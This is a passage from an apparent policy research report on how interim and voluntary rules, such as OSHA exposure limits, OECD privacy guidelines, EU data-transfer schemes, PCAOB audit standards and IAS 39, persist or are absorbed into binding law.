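The size of that payment is misleading. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but Google was already under an FTC order from the year before. A company can also protect itself by promising little, or by wording its promises too vaguely for anyone to prove a breach. California's SB 53 prevents the largest AI developers from staying silent by requiring them to publish a safety framework and follow it.

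### Contracts, insurers and public buyers

Two parties can make a voluntary code enforceable between themselves by writing it into a contract. An insurer can do the same by making compliance with the code a condition of cover, as in Marchant's nanotechnology example.

The Dublin case also shows the limits of a standard's legal force. The Irish judge found that the stone didn't meet the Irish version of EN 13242 and held that Irish Asphalt had broken its duty to supply goods of proper quality. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this part of the dispute was a matter for national law. The judge could rely on tests other than those in the standard, and on tests done later. He also didn't have to presume that stone meeting the standard was fit for its purpose. The presumption of conformity gets a product onto the market, but it doesn't protect the seller from a customer's claim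 over quality.

Governments buy so much that their contract terms can work almost like legislation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) counts procurement among the tools in a government's "power of the purse". It reports that US state laws on AI have mostly dealt with the government's own use of it, and that many added procurement requirements. Under the EU's Directive 98/34, a voluntary agreement between industry and a public authority could count as a de facto regulation, but the specifications in a public tender did not.

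A contract clause binds only those who sign the contract, and the buyer can leave it out of the next contract. But a clause in public contracts can be a first step towards a general law.

### The 1968 list of exposure limits

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association, publishes guideline values for substances in workplace air, set at levels it believes nearly all workers could breathe every day of their working lives without harm. It considers only health, not cost or feasibility, and doesn't intend the values as legal standards.

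The US Department of Labor nevertheless made the 1968 list binding on companies with federal contracts. In 1970, Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which led to the creation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). For two years, OSHA could adopt existing federal standards without public hearings or comments. On 29 May 1971, it extended about 400 of the contractors' limits to industry in general. *Senco Products Inc*, a decision of the commission that hears appeals against OSHA's penalties (OSHRC), notes that the first OSHA text used the 1970 values, so the date of the list is slightly less clear than most accounts suggest.

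OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) recounts that Congress meant the early standards as a starting point, to be "constantly improved and replaced". In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up all at once by lowering 212 limits and adding 164 new ones, which it estimated would prevent 683 deaths a year. Some companies sued because they thought OSHA had put too many substances into one rule, while unions sued because they thought several limits were too lax.

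The Eleventh Circuit threw out the whole update in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), although the parties had challenged only 23 of its 428 limits. The court wanted evidence for each substance that the old limit posed a significant risk, and for each industry that it could meet the new one. OSHA went back to enforcing the old limits in March 1993. It wrote in *Air Contaminants* (1993), the notice that formally restored them, that many were out of date and didn't protect workers well enough.

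OSHA said in 2014 that 95 per cent of its exposure limits had not changed since 1971. It still enforces them, though it calls many of them "outdated and inadequate" and recommends that employers consider stricter ones. The stricter ones include the current values of the ACGIH, which kept revising its voluntary list after the list was copied into law.

The 1968 list counts as absorbed because regulators took over its content. They have kept that content in force for more than 55 years, with no planned end date. Companies that profit from lax limits are only part of the explanation, since even the US Chamber of Commerce supported an update in 2011. The main obstacle is that OSHA could adopt hundreds of limits without a hearing but needs detailed proof to change a single one.

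Copying a code into law doesn't always freeze it like this. OSHA has issued full modern standards for some substances, including benzene, lead and asbestos. States that run their own workplace safety programmes can set stricter limits, and California enforces many of its own. Some states kept the 1989 limits after they stopped applying federally.

### Recommendations that judges have to consider

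The weakest of the six methods applies to recommendations from EU institutions, which by treaty have no binding force. Salvatore Grimaldi, who had worked in Belgium, wanted the Belgian fund for occupational diseases to recognise a condition of his hand. He relied on two Commission recommendations from the 1960s about which diseases countries should cover.

In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that recommendations can't give anyone rights to enforce in court, but that national judges are "bound to take them into consideration", especially where a recommendation helps to explain a national measure adopted to implement it or supplements binding EU rules. A text called a recommendation may still be binding, because judges have to look at its content as well as its title.

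The Court still applies this rule. In a case about the Bulgarian central bank, it extended the duty to a recommendation from the European Banking Authority. Hubkova (2021) thinks the Court did so "quite mechanically" and left the recommendation's legal effects unclear.

Judges must consider an EU recommendation, but they may decide differently. They have no such duty toward a code that an industry association wrote for itself. Still, opponents of a recommendation have few ways to get rid of it. Belgium asked the EU courts to annul a 2014 recommendation on online gambling, which it regarded as a directive in disguise. It lost in 2018 because governments generally can't seek the annulment of a text that doesn't bind them.

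### Why the successor becomes harder to write

If the interim code's successor is a harmonised standard, judges can interpret it and governments can't add to the requirements it covers. The companies, ministries and consumer groups involved therefore have good reason to fight over its wording. The Commission also has to check the standard before publishing its reference. After the 2016 ruling, the European Parliament called for still more control over standards, and the 2024 ruling threatens the income that standards bodies earn from selling their texts.

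Some of this probably slowed drafting, but the rulings don't show that it did. EN 13242 took four years and eight months from the Commission's request to publication, compared with three years on ISO's default track. *James Elliott* came 13 years later, so it can't explain the difference, and one standard is too small a sample. A fair test would compare drafting times for similar products before and after 2016.

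The American limits are better evidence that legal weight delays a replacement. OSHA adopted the original 400 or so within five months of the Act's passage. After losing in court in 1992, it tried again with a shorter list. At a meeting in 1996, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's plan. For several years the agency studied the risks of seven substances and the cost of controlling them, then decided not to propose a rule. Exposure to some of the seven had fallen in the meantime, and for others the remaining analysis would have taken too much staff and money.

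## Case histories from data protection

OSHA could adopt its exposure limits quickly but could hardly change them afterwards. Privacy regulators mostly kept the power to rewrite their early texts, so data protection is a fair test of whether such texts last even without legal obstacles to changing them.

Most of the texts below were never presented as temporary. The exception is a 2021 EU regulation that lets messaging services scan for child abuse material. It is hard law, so it serves only as a comparison, but a useful one because it had an end date from the start.

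### The OECD Privacy Guidelines

In the 1970s several European countries passed laws on computerised personal records, and some restricted sending those records abroad. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, feared that such laws would hinder trade. It asked a group of experts, chaired by the Australian judge Michael Kirby, for guidelines that would bring national laws closer together. The group's mandate left open the possibility of a binding convention later. On 23 September 1980 the OECD's governing council adopted the guidelines as a non-binding recommendation.

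The core of the text is eight short principles, which cover limits on collection, data quality, stating a purpose, keeping to it, security, openness, people's right to see and correct their data, and accountability. For example, a shop that asks for an address to deliver a sofa should say so by the time it takes the address. It shouldn't pass the address to an insurer unless the customer agrees or the law provides for it.

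Legislators borrowed these principles openly. The Australian Privacy Act of 1988 and New Zealand's of 1993 both mention the OECD recommendation in their opening words. In 1996 the Canadian Standards Association published a voluntary privacy code based on the OECD guidelines, and in 2000 Canada's Parliament attached the code to a statute as a schedule and required companies to comply with it. Parliament copied the code so literally that the Act needs a clause explaining that "should" in the schedule marks a recommendation, not an obligation.

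The wording is harder to trace in EU law. The guidelines allow later uses of data that are "not incompatible" with the original purpose, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 forbids further processing that is incompatible with that purpose. But the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, used a similar phrase in a binding treaty opened for signature in January 1981. Officials drafted the guidelines and the treaty at about the same time and in contact with each other, so the wording alone can't show which text the EU's drafters followed.

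The OECD first revised the guidelines in July 2013, almost 33 years after adopting them. It left the eight principles unchanged and added material on data breaches, privacy management inside organisations and national privacy strategies. The experts who prepared the revision thought the balance in the principles was still generally sound, but the American law professor Fred Cate had argued in 2006 that principles of this kind had failed because companies had reduced them to notices and consent forms.

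Two of the five mechanisms fit these documents. Soft law was a planned first step, but towards national statutes rather than the convention, which the OECD never wrote. The 2013 revision is a clear example of layering. Nothing in the guidelines or the revision points to blocked votes or to companies defending the old text. The principles don't mention any specific technology, which is probably the main reason they were slow to become outdated.

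### Binding corporate rules

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 banned the export of personal data to countries without adequate protection, with some exceptions. Under one exception, a national authority could approve a transfer if the exporter offered sufficient safeguards, "in particular" through contracts. Contracts suited a company with one foreign supplier better than a multinational, because a group of 200 companies would need 19,900 contracts if each pair signed its own.

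The directive had also created an advisory group of national data protection authorities, usually called the Article 29 Working Party. In June 2003 the group published a working paper that proposed an alternative to contracts. A multinational could write a single set of internal rules, make them binding on all its companies and staff, and ask the authorities to approve them. The Working Party relied on the words "in particular" in the directive, which imply that contracts are not the only possible safeguard. People whose data the multinational held had to be able to enforce the rules, and one of its companies in the EU had to accept liability for breaches outside the EU.

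The paper was not legally binding, and a company still needed permission in each country. The UK's authority approved General Electric's rules in 2005. That year the Working Party published a cooperation procedure and a checklist, and in 2008 it added a table of the elements it expected to find in such rules. Several national authorities then agreed to rely on one another's reviews. By the time the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, more than 100 corporate groups had been through the procedure.

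Article 47 of the GDPR put this practice into law. It lists 14 elements, including complaint procedures, audits and staff training, most of which applicants already knew from the working papers. An authority now "shall approve" rules that meet the conditions, which entitles the company to approval. The GDPR also kept earlier approvals valid until an authority changes or withdraws them.

The working papers therefore count as absorbed, after almost 15 years. They were not announced as temporary and named no successor. The 2003 paper was presented as a reading of the existing directive, so "planned first step" fits less well here than it does for the OECD. It looks as if legislators codified a practice that already worked. The clause on old approvals is evidence that they took switching costs seriously. Multinationals with approved rules had an obvious interest in Article 47, but the texts don't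 show whether they influenced it.

Soft law continued under the new law. The Working Party wrote new tables of elements to explain Article 47, and in 2023 its successor replaced the main table with further recommendations.

### Guidelines that outlived the group that wrote them

The GDPR replaced the Working Party with the European Data Protection Board, which has more power. On its first day, 25 May 2018, the Board endorsed 16 of the Working Party's documents, on subjects such as consent, fines and the right to move one's data to another service. The Working Party had written these documents for the new law, so the endorsement was an orderly handover. The Board kept the right to revise them and set no date for doing so.

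The European Data Protection Board has since revised several of the guidelines it took over from its predecessor, mostly lightly. Its 2020 guidelines on consent clarified whether a website may refuse visitors who reject cookies and whether scrolling down a page counts as consent, but left the rest of the 2018 text almost unchanged. These guidelines also belong in the "absorbed" category, because the Board adopted its predecessor's text as its own.

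A better example of persistence is an opinion that the Board didn't endorse. The Working Party published it in 2014 to explain when data counts as anonymous, which matters because anonymous data falls outside the law. Lawyers kept citing the opinion after the GDPR repealed the 1995 directive it interpreted, because there was nothing newer. The Board put new guidelines on anonymisation in its work programme for 2021 and 2022 but still hadn't adopted them by early 2025. No outside body could veto them. The most likely explanation for the delay is scarce attention, as with the American audit standards, together with the difficulty of the subject.

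### Transfers to the United States

The United States has no general privacy law for companies, and its experiments with industry self-regulation mostly failed, so it was unlikely to qualify as a country with adequate protection. The European Commission and the US Department of Commerce negotiated a workaround called Safe Harbor, which the Commission recognised on 26 July 2000. To join, a US company published a privacy policy that followed seven principles, such as notice, choice and security, and confirmed to the Department each year that it complied. No regulator inspected the company before it joined, but the FTC could act against it if it broke its commitments. Safe Harbor was a voluntary code, but the Commission's decision to recognise it bound the member states.

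The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the decision on 6 October 2015, in a case that began when Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers. The judges objected mainly that US agencies could override the principles for national security and that Europeans had no legal remedy against this. They did not object to self-certification itself, provided that somebody effectively detects and punishes breaches.

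The Commission recognised a successor, Privacy Shield, on 12 July 2016. It kept seven principles under nearly the same names, tightened their wording and added an ombudsperson for complaints about surveillance. The Court struck down that decision on 16 July 2020, again because of US surveillance and the lack of a proper court. President Biden then signed an executive order that limited surveillance and led to a new review court, and on 10 July 2023 the Commission recognised the Data Privacy Framework. US companies still certify themselves each year to the same Department, under the same seven headings.

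The Department also maintained the list of members while it had no legal effect in the EU. Companies still on the Privacy Shield list in July 2023 didn't have to reapply, but they had until 10 October to update their privacy policies. Some had by then spent three years renewing a certification that no longer justified transfers from the EU. This supports the explanation based on switching costs and expectations, since renewal was cheap and members could reasonably expect a successor similar to the old scheme.

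But the model survived partly because the Court had never condemned it. With thousands of companies waiting for a legal basis, negotiators had a reason to replace only the part that had failed. Under the definitions used here, each scheme was absorbed into the next. None was announced as temporary, though the Commission committed to reviewing all of them.

The third scheme has survived its first court challenge. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. Wery (2025), in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, reports that the General Court upheld it despite the two earlier judgments. Latombe appealed, and the Court of Justice has let Microsoft join the case on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). This is some evidence that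 companies that gain from an existing text help to keep it in place. The evidence is limited because Microsoft is defending the scheme against the prospect of having no scheme, rather than against a better one.

More recently, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC need not be independent of the President. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by Schrems's campaign group noyb, argues that the ruling has major implications for the transfers. *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) reported in July that Schrems had announced a lawsuit. However, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes an American and a European official who help run the framework and who told a conference in November that the ruling is no threat to it. The earlier judgments concerned surveillance, whereas this challenge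 concerns the enforcement of companies' promises, which survived both judgments. The self-certification model itself is therefore more exposed than it was in 2015 or 2020.

### The temporary rule on scanning messages

Some email and chat providers have long checked messages for child sexual abuse material, usually by comparing each image's digital fingerprint with those of known images. On 21 December 2020 a change of definition brought these services under the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law that protects the confidentiality of communications, and the providers lost their legal basis for scanning.

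Legislators responded with Regulation 2021/1232, which exempted voluntary scanning from two articles of the directive until a long-term law was ready. It applied from 2 August 2021 and was set to expire on 3 August 2024, as Digital Policy Alert's *Terminated derogation from ePrivacy Directive* records. The Commission proposed the long-term law on 11 May 2022. The elected Parliament and the Council of national governments, which must both agree on it, are still negotiating.

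The Commission asked to extend the ePrivacy derogation to 3 August 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)777* (2024). The legislators extended it only to 3 April 2026, and the Council approved this in late April 2024, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively approves extension of temporary measures* (2024) reported. In December 2025 the Commission asked for two more years. Talks on that extension broke down on 16 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), and the derogation expired on 3 April.

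The interim rules were back within four months. The Council adopted its version on 2 July, and the Parliament voted on it on 9 July. Any change at that stage needs an absolute majority of 360 members, as the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) explains, so members who don't vote in effect support the Council's text. Enough members voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, from the rules. The Council accepted the amendments in a written procedure that ended on 23 July, as its *Voting result* (2026) records. It said that accepting them did not settle its position on the long-term law, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

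The new regulation applies until 3 April 2028. By then, the temporary exemption, first planned for three years, will have run for six years and eight months, apart from the gap.

Talks on the permanent law were due to end on 8 December 2026, but a sixth round in late September produced no agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). According to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, the Council and the Commission want to make the interim rule permanent. The Parliament wants to prevent that and to have compulsory searches aimed at suspects instead. Negotiators also disagree about what to scan for. At least nine countries favour searching for known images, new images and attempts by adults to groom children, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in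 the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The Parliament would allow scanning only for known images. If the talks fail, the interim rule continues to 2028.

Of the five mechanisms, blocked votes have the clearest support in the documents. Shaffer and Pollack's point about disagreement applies too. Governments that like the interim rule lose little by holding out, since it is their fallback. The Parliament gains from a lapse, and it used the one in 2026 to get encrypted messages excluded. Five companies (Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo) scan under the rule, so the network benefits in the ten-firm example can't explain much.

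The case also qualifies the prediction that a deadline brings a successor. Two deadlines passed, and each time the legislators adopted another temporary rule, because a two-year extension is much easier to agree on than a permanent law. The expiry date still had force. The exemption ended on 3 April 2026, whereas a company can keep following a voluntary code after its end date.

Making the rule permanent would also weaken its legal defence, because judges reviewing it would presumably notice two passages in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the law. In one, from the final text published by the Council of the EU, the legislators justify the rule partly as a "temporary and strictly limited" exemption. In the other, reproduced in the Council's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), they warn about restrictions that "permanently involve a general and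 indiscriminate monitoring" of all users.

### The five facts for each case

| | Start year | Stated end condition | Planned length | Actual length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Privacy Guidelines | 1980 | None | None | 46 years so far, 33 before the first revision | Absorbed into national laws; the original is still in use |
| Working papers on binding corporate rules | 2003 | None | None | Almost 15 years | Absorbed into the GDPR |
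| Working Party guidelines on the GDPR | 2016 | None | None | Up to 10 years so far | Absorbed by the Board |
| EU-US self-certification | 2000 | None | None | 26 years so far, with two gaps in legal effect | Absorbed twice |
| Scanning regulation (hard law) | 2021 | Long-term law, or 3 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 years 4 months so far, with a gap | Persisted |

"Absorbed" is the most common outcome in this table partly because most of these texts had no planned end date and so could not outlast one. The only case with a date missed it, and it concerns an unusually divisive subject.

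### The formal codes that few industries wrote

The EU also gave industries an official way to write their own rules. Under Article 27 of the 1995 directive, trade associations could submit national codes of conduct to a national authority and EU-wide codes to the Working Party. In more than 20 years, the Working Party fully approved only one, for direct marketing, in 2003.

The GDPR expanded the system in Articles 40 and 41. Vander Maelen (2020), in *From opt-in to obligation*, sees these articles as a "hardening" of what had been soft law. A code for private companies now needs a monitoring body, accredited by the authority, that can suspend members who break the rules. An EU-wide code also needs an opinion from the Board, and the Commission can then declare it generally valid. In return, membership helps companies show that they comply, though it creates no presumption of conformity, and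 the authority takes it into account when setting a fine.

The Belgian and French authorities approved the first two EU-wide codes, both for cloud providers, in 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect. National authorities have approved others for their own countries, but there are still few for a law that covers nearly every organisation in the EU.

Vander Maelen expected codes of this kind to be quicker to adopt and revise than formal regulation. So far, codes that need official approval have not been. He also warned that running industry and government systems side by side can duplicate costs. The Working Party's papers had neither problem. The authorities wrote them without asking an industry to agree or anyone to join, and every company in the EU could use them on the day they came out.

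Counting only officially approved codes would make soft law seem almost irrelevant to European data protection, because the texts that shaped the field were working papers and opinions that never went through the approval procedure.

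## Case histories from finance and accounting

Finance is a better test than data protection of whether interim texts last, because three of its texts were meant to be interim. Two others, both about credit rating agencies, were not labelled interim. One of these lasted for decades anyway, and EU legislation overtook the other within five years.

Only the two rating agency texts were soft law. Private bodies wrote the other three, and regulators or governments then made companies or their auditors follow them.

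### The American audit standards

The quality control rules that end on 15 December 2026 are a small part of what the PCAOB borrowed in April 2003. The Board couldn't leave a gap in the standards, because SEC staff rejected any audit report that didn't cite generally accepted auditing standards. The release in the AICPA volume gives continuity as the reason for borrowing.

J. Robert Brown, then a PCAOB Board member, recalled in an October 2020 statement that the Board had committed itself to re-examining its interim standards "as soon as possible". Gary Gensler, who became chair of the SEC in 2021, said in the SEC's *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules* in August 2024 that 42 of the 49 interim standards (86 per cent) were still in use when he arrived, after 18 years.

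Many of the PCAOB's interim auditing standards were already old when it adopted them. The standard on going concern, which covers whether a company is likely to stay in business, dates from 1989. Meanwhile, the AICPA kept revising its own standards for private company audits, much as the ACGIH kept revising its exposure limits.

The Board did try to replace some of the interim standards. In 2010 it proposed new rules on confirmations, such as the letters an auditor sends to a client's bank to check a balance. Auditors and companies complained that the proposal was too prescriptive, and the Board set it aside (Ho, 2022, *Refreshed PCAOB Agenda Items are 'Oldies but Goodies,' Says Founding Member*). In 2019 it dropped a project on information that companies publish outside their audited accounts, partly because auditors feared the extra work. These two episodes are better evidence than any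 of the data protection cases that companies can delay the replacement of a text they benefit from.

The Board's leadership mattered too. Brown protested in 2020 that the Board had also dropped its projects on going concern and on illegal acts by clients, although investors had asked for both. A new chair, Erica Williams, revived them in 2022. In *PCAOB Chair Williams Remarks on 20th Anniversary of Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, she said "far too many" of the interim standards were unchanged and current projects would deal with more than half of those that remained.

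One result was AS 1000, which the Board adopted on 13 May 2024 and the SEC approved that August. It merged four interim standards, on the auditor's responsibilities, independence, training and due care, and the Board withdrew a fifth, on what it means for accounts to be "presented fairly". The PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024) reaffirmed the old principles and mostly tidied up the wording. The most concrete change was that auditors now have 14 days instead of 45 to complete their files. Under the definitions used here, the Board absorbed these standards, which had lasted 21 years and eight months when AS 1000 took effect for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024.

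After another change of leadership, the Board dropped almost every pending project in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). In June it asked the public which projects to take up, according to Ho's *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (2026). The project on illegal acts is now back for the second time. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page, as it stood in November, also lists work on fraud, going concern and independence. Only the independence project has a proposal date, in early 2027. The remaining interim standards still apply largely as the Board adopted them in 2003.

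An auditor could easily overlook that the PCAOB's interim standards are interim. In 2015 the Board renumbered all its standards in a single series, so the borrowed standard on due care, formerly AU section 230, became AS 1015 and looked like any other.

### Accounting for loans and derivatives

Accountants have long disagreed about how to value financial instruments, such as loans, bonds and derivatives. Suppose a bank buys a bond for €100 and the market price falls to €80. Under fair value accounting, the bank reports the bond at €80 and a loss of €20, whereas under cost accounting it keeps reporting about €100 as long as it expects the borrower to pay.

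The International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC), a private body, began work on accounting for financial instruments in the late 1980s. It published drafts in 1991, 1994 and 1998, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IASC Puts Derivatives on the Balance Sheet* (1999). Its members couldn't agree on how to measure these instruments. According to Treasury Today, the target date was close in 1998 and the committee had almost nothing ready, so it based its standard, IAS 39, almost entirely on American rules and intended it only as an interim solution.

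Work on a successor had already begun. From 1997 the IASC took part in a working group of standard setters from 13 countries, which considered reporting all financial instruments at fair value, according to IAS Plus' *Financial instruments* page. Banks in particular opposed the idea, and it was not adopted. IAS 39 remained in force because the disagreement that had led to this interim standard also prevented its replacement.

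The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which succeeded the IASC in 2001, adopted IAS 39 that April and revised it in 2003, according to the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 39 Financial Instruments*. Revisions and guidance accumulated throughout. HMRC's *Corporate Finance Manual*, written for British tax inspectors, calls IAS 39 by far the most difficult standard the accounting body had produced and mentions the extensive questions and answers published in 2000 to explain it. Companies that had paid to learn the standard had little reason to want a new one. The EU, which has required listed groups to use international standards since 2005, adopted IAS 39 without some of its limits on hedging because banks objected to them.

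Work on replacing IAS 39 began before the worst of the 2008 crisis. The IASB and its American counterpart published a discussion paper on simplifying the rules in March 2008, as EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on accounting standards, notes in its project history. Lehman Brothers failed six months later. The IASB first responded by amending IAS 39. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, it skipped its usual consultation and let banks stop reporting some assets at their collapsed market prices.

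The crisis did change the content of IFRS 9, the successor to IAS 39. Critics said that banks had recorded their losses too late and all at once in 2008, and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies asked for better rules in April 2009. Under IAS 39, a bank could record a loss on a loan only when it had evidence of trouble, such as a missed payment. IFRS 9 requires it to record some expected losses soon after lending. For example, if a bank makes 1,000 loans of €10,000 each and expects ten borrowers to default within a year, at a loss of €6,000 each, it records €60,000. If a loan becomes much riskier, the bank has to count expected losses over the loan's whole life.

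The IASB issued the first part of IFRS 9 in November 2009 and the full standard in July 2014. Companies had to apply it from 1 January 2018, 19 years after the IASC had issued IAS 39 and more than nine years after Lehman's failure.

Even then, the old text didn't go away completely. Hedge accounting is the clearest example. An airline might buy fuel contracts this year to fix the price of next year's fuel. If fuel becomes cheaper, the airline loses €1 million on the contracts now and saves roughly the same amount on fuel next year. Hedge accounting lets the airline report the loss and the saving in the same year. IFRS 9 has its own version of these rules, but companies may keep using those in IAS 39, as Wikipedia's *IAS 39* explains. The IASB allowed this because it hadn't finished its rules for hedging whole portfolios, which matter most to banks.

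The IASB also carried most of the old requirements on a company's own debts, and on when a company may remove an asset from its books, into the new standard. According to the IASB's explanation of its reasons, it did not reconsider them. It replaced the rules on loan losses and left the old rules on hedging in use.

### The stopgap for insurers

The IASB planned from the start to replace IFRS 4, its standard on insurance contracts. The IASC had begun an insurance project in 1997, but companies in many countries were due to switch to international standards in 2005, and the IASB couldn't finish in time. The IASB's *History of the project* explains that the Board therefore split the work into two phases, with IFRS 4 as a stopgap in the first.

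IFRS 4 let insurers keep most of their existing accounting methods, with a few limits. For example, they couldn't set money aside for catastrophes that might occur under future contracts, and they had to check that their liabilities were adequate. Eight of the IASB's 14 members voted for the standard and six dissented (IASB, *Approval by the Board of IFRS 4 issued in March 2004*, 2004).

The results were hard to compare. Suppose two insurers have each promised to pay a customer €1,000 in 20 years. One values that promise using the 4 per cent interest rate that applied when it sold the policy, and reports a liability of €456. The other uses a current rate of 1 per cent and reports €820.

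The second phase took much longer than the first. The IASB published a discussion paper in 2007 and full drafts in 2010 and 2013, before issuing IFRS 17 in May 2017, according to IAS Plus' *IFRS 17* page. It set the start date at 2021, then moved it to 2023. By then, IFRS 4 had been in place for 18 years and nine months.

The stopgap standard IFRS 4 also prolonged the use of an earlier one, IAS 39. Insurers didn't want to change their accounting for investments in 2018 and then for policies a few years later. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 4 Insurance Contracts* page mentions a 2016 amendment that addressed this problem. It allowed companies whose main business was insurance to put off IFRS 9, so many of them kept applying IAS 39 until 2023.

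No crisis or scandal forced the change to IFRS 17, the planned successor to the interim standard. The IASB kept the project on its agenda for 16 years until it had a version that enough members could accept.

### A label for rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the SEC began using their ratings in its net capital rule, which requires stockbrokers to hold enough assets to cover their debts. Brokers must value their bonds at a discount, which is larger for riskier bonds. If the discount is 5 per cent for well-rated bonds and 15 per cent for others, a $1 million bond counts as $950,000 if it is well rated and $850,000 if it is not.

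To specify whose ratings counted, the SEC referred to "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" (NRSROs), but it never defined the term. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* describes how an agency that wanted the status asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter. In it, the staff stated that they wouldn't recommend enforcement against a broker that relied on the agency's ratings. The Congressional Research Service (2024) summed up the SEC's approach as "we know it when we see it". The staff recognised three agencies at first (Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch) and only four more by 2000.

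The letters were informal advice from officials, yet other rules came to depend on them. Anyone who wanted to limit a pension fund or an insurer to safe bonds needed a test of safety, and the SEC's list was the easiest to borrow. By 2007, federal and state legislators and regulators were using the NRSRO label to grant benefits or impose requirements, according to the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007). Congress had used it to define a type of small business security and to exempt certain companies from the law on investment funds.

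Each time other rule-writers borrowed the label, it became harder for the SEC to change or drop without disturbing their rules. The borrowing also strengthened the rating agencies that already had the label. A newcomer had to show that investors across the country relied on its ratings, but investors had less reason to rely on ratings that didn't count under the rules.

The three big credit rating agencies still rated the energy company Enron a sound investment four days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress ordered the SEC to report on the industry and based its findings in the *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* partly on that report. The Act, passed on 29 September, replaced the letters with formal registration but kept the label. Under *15 USC 78o7*, agencies that already held a letter were excused from one of the new requirements, certification by large investors.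 The label counts as absorbed because it went into statute after 31 years.

The next crisis led to more rules for rating agencies and less use of ratings in other rules. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their regulations, and in December 2013 the SEC removed them from the net capital rule, for which it had created the label. Ten rating agencies still held the label in March 2024, and the three that had held it since 1975 earned 91 per cent of the revenue.

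### The IOSCO code

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's securities regulators, published principles for rating agencies in 2003 and added detail in its *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* in December 2004. Few countries then had laws on the subject. Agencies were supposed to write the measures into their own codes of conduct, but nobody could punish them for refusing.

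IOSCO did not present its code for credit rating agencies as temporary. In 2006 the European Commission decided against legislation, in effect relying on the voluntary code, and asked a committee of national securities regulators to report each year on whether agencies followed it.

Then securities backed by American home loans, many of them top-rated, collapsed in value. IOSCO revised the code in May 2008. When it checked in March 2009, 7 of the 21 agencies it reviewed had adopted the revisions, according to the trade magazine StrategicRISK. IOSCO listed the proposed EU regulation among the possible reasons why the others had not. Agencies presumably saw little point in rewriting codes that a law would soon supersede.

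The European regulators found something similar among 24 agencies. Eight had codes in line with the 2008 version of IOSCO's code and six with the 2004 version, according to InsureReinsure. Six had adopted no code, though four of those still claimed to adhere to IOSCO's.

In April 2009 the G20 leaders asked for all credit rating agencies whose ratings were used for regulation to be registered and overseen by the end of that year, in line with the IOSCO code (communiqué reproduced in ESMA, 2015). In September the EU adopted *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009), whose recitals state that the agencies failed to reflect worsening market conditions early enough in their ratings.

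The code had thus stood alone in the EU for less than five years. It still exists, though, and IOSCO published a new version in 2015. The regulation's recitals encourage agencies to follow the code voluntarily. Since the G20 had asked for rules consistent with the code, the regulation is better described as absorbing it than replacing it.

### Planned and actual lengths

| | Start year | Stated end condition | Planned length | Actual length | Outcome |
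|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interim audit standards | 2003 | The Board's review of each standard | None | 23 years 7 months so far; 21 years 8 months for those merged into AS 1000 | Some absorbed or replaced, the rest still in use |
| IAS 39 | 1998 | A full standard on financial instruments | None | 19 years; 28 so far for hedging | Partly replaced, partly absorbed; hedging rules persisted |
| IFRS 4 | 2004 | The end of the insurance project | None | 18 years 9 months | Replaced |
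| SEC staff letters on rating agencies | 1975 | None | None | 31 years | Absorbed |
| IOSCO code | 2004 | None | None | Almost 5 years in the EU before the regulation; 22 years so far as a text | Absorbed into EU law; the original is still in use |

None of the five texts had a planned duration, so their overruns can't be calculated. Three were called interim, but their drafters tied the end to an event they controlled themselves, such as finishing a review, and set no date for it. All three lasted 18 years or more.

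Deadlines played a part in these cases at the beginning. The PCAOB needed standards before it could start work, so it borrowed the profession's rulebook. The IASC met its 1998 target date by borrowing the American accounting rules, and the IASB was ready for 2005 because it accepted whatever insurers were already doing. Once these deadlines had passed, nothing comparable forced the three bodies to write the successors. An end date set in advance might have done so, although the EU missed two such dates with its rule on scanning messages.

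### Whether crises do what reviews don't

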